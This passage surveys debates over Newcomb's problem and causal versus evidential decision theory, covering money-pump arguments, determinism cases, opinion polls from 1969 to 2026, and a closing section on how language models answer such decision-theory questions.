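In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer sharpen the complaint about foreseeable losses. A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 into each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both know that her predictions are right 75% of the time and that the buyer cannot make his choice unpredictable to her.

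The seller predicted at most one purchase, so at least one of the boxes contains $3. The buyer's probabilities that each box is full must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Buying that box seems to be worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so CDT recommends buying. But whichever box he buys, there is only a 25% chance that it contains the money, so his expected return is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. He knows this, and he could have kept his dollar.

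Lewis's answer about wealth helps the buyer less than it helps a two-boxer. She can say that nobody offered her the million, but he could have avoided any loss by not buying. He can still insist that the causal comparison is the one that matters. The other box probably had $3 in it, so his mistake was to pick the wrong box, not to buy one. That is true, but the seller would probably have left the other box empty if he had been about to pick it.

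Causal theorists who treat deliberation as gradual can point out that the buyer's preference is unstable, as in Death in Damascus. But even when he is evenly torn between the two boxes, each looks worth at least $0.50, so he still buys. He could make money by tossing a coin that the seller cannot predict, since he would then have at least an even chance of finding $3. A causal theorist may therefore deny that anyone could be in the buyer's position. But the seller need not be a near-perfect predictor, since she profits whenever she is right more than two-thirds of the time.

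Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a version in which a buyer who follows CDT is certain to lose money. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer expects to lose $0.25 on Tuesday, so he pays, although he could get the same result for nothing by declining to buy. Causal theorists can reply, as they did to Ahmed, that on Monday he does not yet control Tuesday's choice. That reply is consistent, but he still pays to prevent himself from making a choice that he believes will be rational.

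### If the laws fix everything

CDT also faces a problem that doesn't involve a predictor. Suppose the laws of nature are deterministic, so that the past and the laws together fix everything you do. If you had chosen differently, either the past would have been different or something would have broken the laws. On Lewis's account, the most similar world in which you choose differently has the same past until shortly before your choice, when a small "miracle" occurs, meaning an event that our laws do not allow.

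McNamara retells a case that Arif Ahmed published in 2013. You are almost certain that a particular set of deterministic laws, L, is true, and you know that you cannot affect whether it is. You must choose between a bet that pays $1 if L is true and one that pays $1 if L is false. Clearly you should bet on L. But suppose you do and win. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, if you had bet against L, a small miracle would have occurred, L would have been false, and you would have won that bet too. So betting against L would win whenever betting on L would, and a version of CDT that uses these counterfactuals can never rate betting on L higher.

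Holding the laws fixed and letting the past vary only changes which bet causes trouble, because it implies that you would win if you bet that the universe began differently from how it actually began. But determinism does not directly help one-boxers. If a different choice would have required a last-minute miracle, the forecast and the boxes would still have been the same. They would also have been the same on a rival account by Cian Dorr, in which the laws hold everywhere and only microscopic details of the past are different.

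James Joyce has argued that some of these cases are not real decision problems, because a person who faces one cannot see herself as free to take either bet. Dmitri Gallow instead evaluates each counterfactual with a causal model, setting the choice and leaving the other variables alone. One model then implies that the laws would still have held if you had chosen differently, and another implies that the universe would still have begun in the same way. These cannot both be true, so Gallow does not allow us to combine them. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* (2023) objects that, on this view, someone should accept a bet on the laws and a bet on the initial conditions, but cannot evaluate a single bet equivalent to both.

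McNamara keeps the counterfactuals but lets their meaning depend more on context, which gives the right answer in Ahmed's cases while still recommending both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Such a repair must choose what to hold fixed, because in a deterministic world a player cannot suppose that she chooses differently while holding fixed both the laws and the whole past. One-boxers can ask, as Horgan did in 1981, why a player facing the boxes should hold the forecast fixed instead of the predictor's accuracy.

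## Whether opinion moved: surveys and polls from 1969 to 2026

The surveys give little sign that one-boxing has become more popular since 1969, although it now has many more defences. Most of Gardner's readers already preferred one box in 1973, and philosophers who take a side still tend to prefer two. The clearest change is the arrival of a third group, the online community around LessWrong, which strongly favours one box and has discussed and developed timeless and updateless decision theory (TDT and UDT).

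Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, then researchers at the Foundational Research Institute, collected all the polls on the problem that they could find. *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, a summary posted on LessWrong, reports that philosophers lean towards two boxes and that specialists in decision theory lean that way more strongly. Most other groups are closer to an even split, with a tilt towards one box, and the largest polls are the closest to even.

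The table lists the main counts. The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the PhilPapers surveys in 2009 and 2020, asking philosophers for their views on well-known disputes in the field.

| Date | Population | Sample | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Nozick's friends and students | "A large number", with no count | Standard problem | Almost even |
| 1973 | Readers who wrote to Gardner | First 148 letters | Standard problem, in a magazine column | 89 one box, 37 two boxes, 22 neither |
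| 1992 | Students in Shafir and Tversky's experiment | 40 | $20 for certain, and either $250 or nothing; the predictor is a computer program | 65% one box, 35% two boxes |
| 2009 | Professional philosophers (PhilPapers) | 931 | "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" | 31% two boxes, 21% one box, 47% other |
| 2009 | Undergraduates (PhilPapers) | 217 | Same as above | 18% one box, 16% two boxes, 65% other |
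| 2016 | Readers of the *Guardian* website | More than 30,000 votes | Standard problem, in an online article | 53.5% one box, 46.5% two boxes |
| By 2017 | LessWrong members | Two annual surveys | One box or two | A very large majority for one box |
| 2020 | Professional philosophers (PhilPapers) | About 1,800 took part | Same as in 2009 | 39.0% two boxes, 31.2% one box |

### The public

Nozick's near-even split was his impression of his friends' and students' views, not a count. Gardner's figures are firmer. Of the 126 readers who chose a side, 71% took one box. Of the 22 who did not, 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, four argued that the predictor could not exist, and five recommended some form of cheating. Among these five was Robert Pitkin, a magazine editor, who proposed scanning the boxes first and never opening an empty one.

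People who write to a magazine about a mathematical puzzle are not typical of the public, or even of the magazine's readers, so the difference between Nozick's half and Gardner's 71% doesn't show that anyone changed their mind between 1969 and 1973. But the letters to Gardner show that one-boxing was popular among interested amateurs long before any formal theory recommended it without also recommending that smokers with the hidden gene quit.

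Shafir and Tversky found a similar majority in 1992, in the experiment whose data Neal later used. Forty students read that a computer program had analysed their earlier choices and predicted what they would do next. They could take a guaranteed $20 plus a box that might hold $250, or take the box alone. Twenty-six (65%) took the box alone. The sample was small, so the true share among students like these could be anywhere from about 50% to 80%.

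The prisoner's dilemmas that the students had played first gave a more surprising result. Only 3% cooperated when they learned that the other player had defected, and 16% did when they learned that the other player had cooperated, but 37% cooperated when they didn't know what the other player had done. Some students must have cooperated when they didn't know the other player's choice, even though they would have defected on learning it, whichever it was.

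Shafir and Tversky suggested that people in this position engage in "quasi-magical" thinking, acting as if their choice could influence what the other player has already done, although they would deny believing this. On this view, a typical one-boxer behaves as though she had a false belief about causes, but doesn't actually hold it.

The figures also fit a more charitable explanation. Suppose a student thinks the other player probably reasons as she does. Her own choice is then good evidence about the other player's until she learns what that player did, after which it is no evidence. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should therefore cooperate when she doesn't know the other player's choice and defect when she does. We can't tell from Shafir and Tversky's experiment whether the students were following this reasoning or acting as if they could influence the other player's choice,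 even though they knew they couldn't.

When the *Guardian* asked its readers in 2016, the majority for one box was smaller, at 53.5%. This doesn't show that the public had moved towards two boxes, because different people were answering differently worded questions. Nobody seems to have put the same question to comparable samples of the public decades apart. In the available results, one box has usually come out ahead, but the margin varies a lot and there is no upward trend that could be attributed to TDT.

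### What a poll is asking

Nozick came to think that people's confidence in the two arguments depends on the sums involved. According to Slate, he observed that even resolute two-boxers switch if the clear box holds only $1, and that nearly all one-boxers switch if it holds $900,000. He took this as a sign that almost nobody is completely sure of either argument. In Shafir and Tversky's version, the certain prize was 8% of the uncertain one, so by Lewis's formula the predictor had to be right more than 54% of the time for EDT to favour one box, compared with 50.05% in the standard version.

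One of Gardner's correspondents, the political scientist William Riker, thought that one-boxers and two-boxers might differ only in how much they valued additional money. Nozick replied that if Riker were right, we would expect them to disagree about ordinary gambles too, but they need not.

People also imagine different predictors. Slate's writer would "certainly" take both boxes if the predictor relied on statistics about groups of people. If it were a genie or a god, he would probably take one, for fear that his choice might affect the prediction through backward causation or some kind of timeless knowledge. His answer to a poll that describes the predictor only as very reliable would therefore depend on which kind he pictured.

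In the comments on *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, one reader suspected that most versions of the question amount to "do you think you can fool Omega?" (Omega is the usual name for the predictor on LessWrong.) If so, many two-boxers in public polls have rejected the premise that the predictor is reliable. This may be true of some of them, but another commenter pointed out that it cannot explain why experts take both boxes. Decision theorists understand that the player cannot outwit the predictor. Causal theorists such as James Joyce agree that a player would gain by becoming a one-boxer beforehand, which would make no sense if they expected the predictor to fail.

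Pollsters could separate some of these groups with a second question. Suppose you have played the game but can't remember what you chose and don't yet know what you won. Would you rather learn that you took one box or both? A two-boxer who accepts that the predictor is reliable should hope to hear that she took one box, since she would then probably be a millionaire, and still think that taking both was the right choice. Someone who hopes to hear that she took both has probably not accepted that the predictor is reliable.

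### Professional philosophers

In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 31% of the main group of professional philosophers favored taking two boxes and 21% favored taking one. Most of the remaining 47% were probably unfamiliar with the problem. Among all 3,226 respondents, who included students and others outside the main group, 39% said they did not know the problem well enough to answer, as did more than half of the undergraduates.

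In 2020, 39.0% of respondents favored two boxes and 31.2% favored one. Both shares rose from 2009, but that may reflect how the surveys treated people who didn't know the problem, and the 2020 survey also drew on a wider range of departments. It is safer to compare only the philosophers who chose a side, of whom about 40% took one box in 2009 and 44% in 2020.

This shift towards one-boxing is small. Fewer than 500 philosophers chose a side in 2009, so chance alone could have put that year's figure about four points too high or too low. Even if the change is real, the survey does not explain it, because it had no question about reasons. A philosopher who took one box in 2020 might have been convinced by functional decision theory (FDT), by Ahmed's defence of EDT, or simply by the prospect of a million dollars.

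Of the thirty or so decision theorists in the 2009 survey, about six in ten took two boxes and about a quarter took one. This is some evidence that the causal theorists' case becomes more persuasive when people work through it in detail. But most of these specialists learned the subject when causal decision theory (CDT) was already the leading view, and people who found it absurd may have specialised in something else.

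Individual philosophers have changed their minds, though not always by switching camps. According to Slate, Nozick was a lukewarm two-boxer before he decided to give weight to both arguments.

### LessWrong

Two of the surveys that Oesterheld and Treutlein found were LessWrong's own, and in both a very large majority took one box. Some other polls gave similar results, apparently because they reached much the same kind of people. No other group in the table favors one answer so heavily. But we can't tell from two surveys of an established community whether its members agreed from the start or came to agree over time.

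TDT cannot be the whole explanation. Yudkowsky defended one-boxing in his 2008 essay on winning, before he published the theory, so anyone who found the community through his writing already knew his view. Readers who thought the essay foolish had less reason to stay. Many newcomers would have favoured one box anyway, as most of Gardner's readers and more than half of the *Guardian*'s did.

On the other hand, the community's majority for one box is well above the share in any public poll, and some members say they changed their minds. One said he came to take one box after deciding that the only way to rank decision theories was by how often they win in realistic situations. He also stopped worrying that "acausal control" sounded like a contradiction, and learned that some theories recommend one box without giving bad advice about smoking. Yudkowsky's example of the daughter who needs a serum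 finally convinced him.

The existence of a formal theory mattered to this reader because it removed an objection to a choice he already found tempting. We cannot tell from one testimony how common such conversions were. That would have required asking new members for their answer when they joined and again after they had read about TDT. The summary's author had no strong opinion on whether LessWrong influences people's answers or attracts people who would have taken one box anyway.

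Not everyone in the community agrees. One commenter on the summary defended two-boxing with the usual dominance argument. He stressed that Nozick's predictor has an excellent record but is not infallible, and he thought one-boxers were assuming perfect foresight. Another commenter replied that most one-boxers would still take one box if the predictor were only nearly perfect.

### What people find persuasive

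The reasons people give do not always match the theories philosophers have built for them. In a blog post called *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes teaching the problem to undergraduates. The class divided as usual, but few of the one-boxers were reasoning as evidential theorists. After some discussion, many one-boxers agreed that their argument also supported taking one box when both boxes are transparent, where EDT recommends taking both.

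The students argued that committing to one box makes it likely that the predictor will fill it. As Schwarz says, nobody disputes this for a player who hears about the game before the prediction and can bind herself. He uses "bind" in a strict sense, in which the player turns her future self into something like an automaton that carries out the plan without making a decision of its own. The students' argument is weaker for a player in the second of Burgess's two stages, who can no longer influence the prediction.

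Generalising from one philosopher's classes is risky. But if many one-boxers think this way, a poll on Newcomb's problem is a poor measure of support for EDT, because those voters reason more like Gauthier or Wei Dai. This would also help explain why updateless theories found a ready audience, since they develop a thought that beginners already have.

The students' answers are also hard to explain as quasi-magical thinking. If one-boxers merely act as if they could still influence something unknown, they should no longer be tempted to take one box when they can see the money. Many of Schwarz's students accepted that their reasoning applied even then, though agreeing to this in a seminar is easier than leaving a visible $1,000 behind.

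Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who rejects CDT, gives a different account of what moved him in a 2021 essay on whether we can control the past. He feels the attraction of two-boxing and describes a version of the problem that strengthens it. Your great-grandfather, who died long ago and whose predictions were right about 80% of the time, predicted your choice and left the boxes in the attic for your eighteenth birthday. You can see the thousand dollars through the glass. EDT still recommends leaving it there, and Carlsmith finds that hard to take seriously.

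The case that convinced him is a prisoner's dilemma between two exact copies of a deterministic program. Each cares only about its own money and must either send the other $1 million or take $1,000 for itself. They are too far apart to signal each other in time, but they receive identical inputs, so they must make the same choice.

Carlsmith asks you to imagine that you are one of the copies and that each of you has a whiteboard. Whatever you write on yours will also appear on the other, light-years away. If someone offered you $10 million to make the two boards differ, you would fail however hard you tried. He concludes that you control what your copy writes, in the sense of control that matters when you decide what to do, even though you have no causal influence on it. You should therefore send the million, because your copy will then send a million to you.

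Like Yudkowsky, he also objects to the forecasts behind CDT's advice. If you start out 99% sure that your copy will take the thousand, then under CDT sending the money is worth $10,000 and taking the thousand is worth $11,000, even though you know you will end up with $1 million if you send the money.

This argument does not depend on commitment. Carlsmith says that he could make it just as well after the copying as before, and that cooperating does not strike him as an irrational act that he would benefit from being disposed to perform. He differs from Schwarz's students on this, although he and they would all take one box.

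Carlsmith's example is vivid, but it adds no premise that a committed causal theorist must accept, and Lewis would have taken the thousand even here. It is also most persuasive when the copy is perfect. Carlsmith thinks small differences, such as a red hat for one copy and a blue hat for the other, would leave the two choices strongly correlated and the argument largely intact. But a great-grandfather who is right 80% of the time is much further from a perfect copy, and in that case Carlsmith is tempted to take the second box. He is also unsure what should replace CDT. He suspects a good theory would have us follow the policy we would have wanted to commit to before learning some of what we now know, but he doesn't know how much we should pretend to forget.

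### Language models

Researchers have also put such problems to language models. In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions, some testing whether a model can work out what CDT and EDT recommend and others asking what it would do itself. Models that did better on the first kind tended to favour EDT on the second. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic as finding the same correlation when it tested Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports it again. However, people who worked on the questions explained in comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the earlier test, that EDT and FDT give the same answer to almost all of them, so the trend could equally be towards FDT. In informal votes that the company Opper ran on Newcomb's problem itself, all six models in one group and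 10 of 13 in another took one box. Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was. Six went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, but GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and never at 100%. None of this is independent support for one-boxing, because the models learned from human writing that includes the philosophical literature and LessWrong. In one user's informal test, Claude Fable took both boxes when asked in the ordinary way and one box when told to ignore what most philosophers think.
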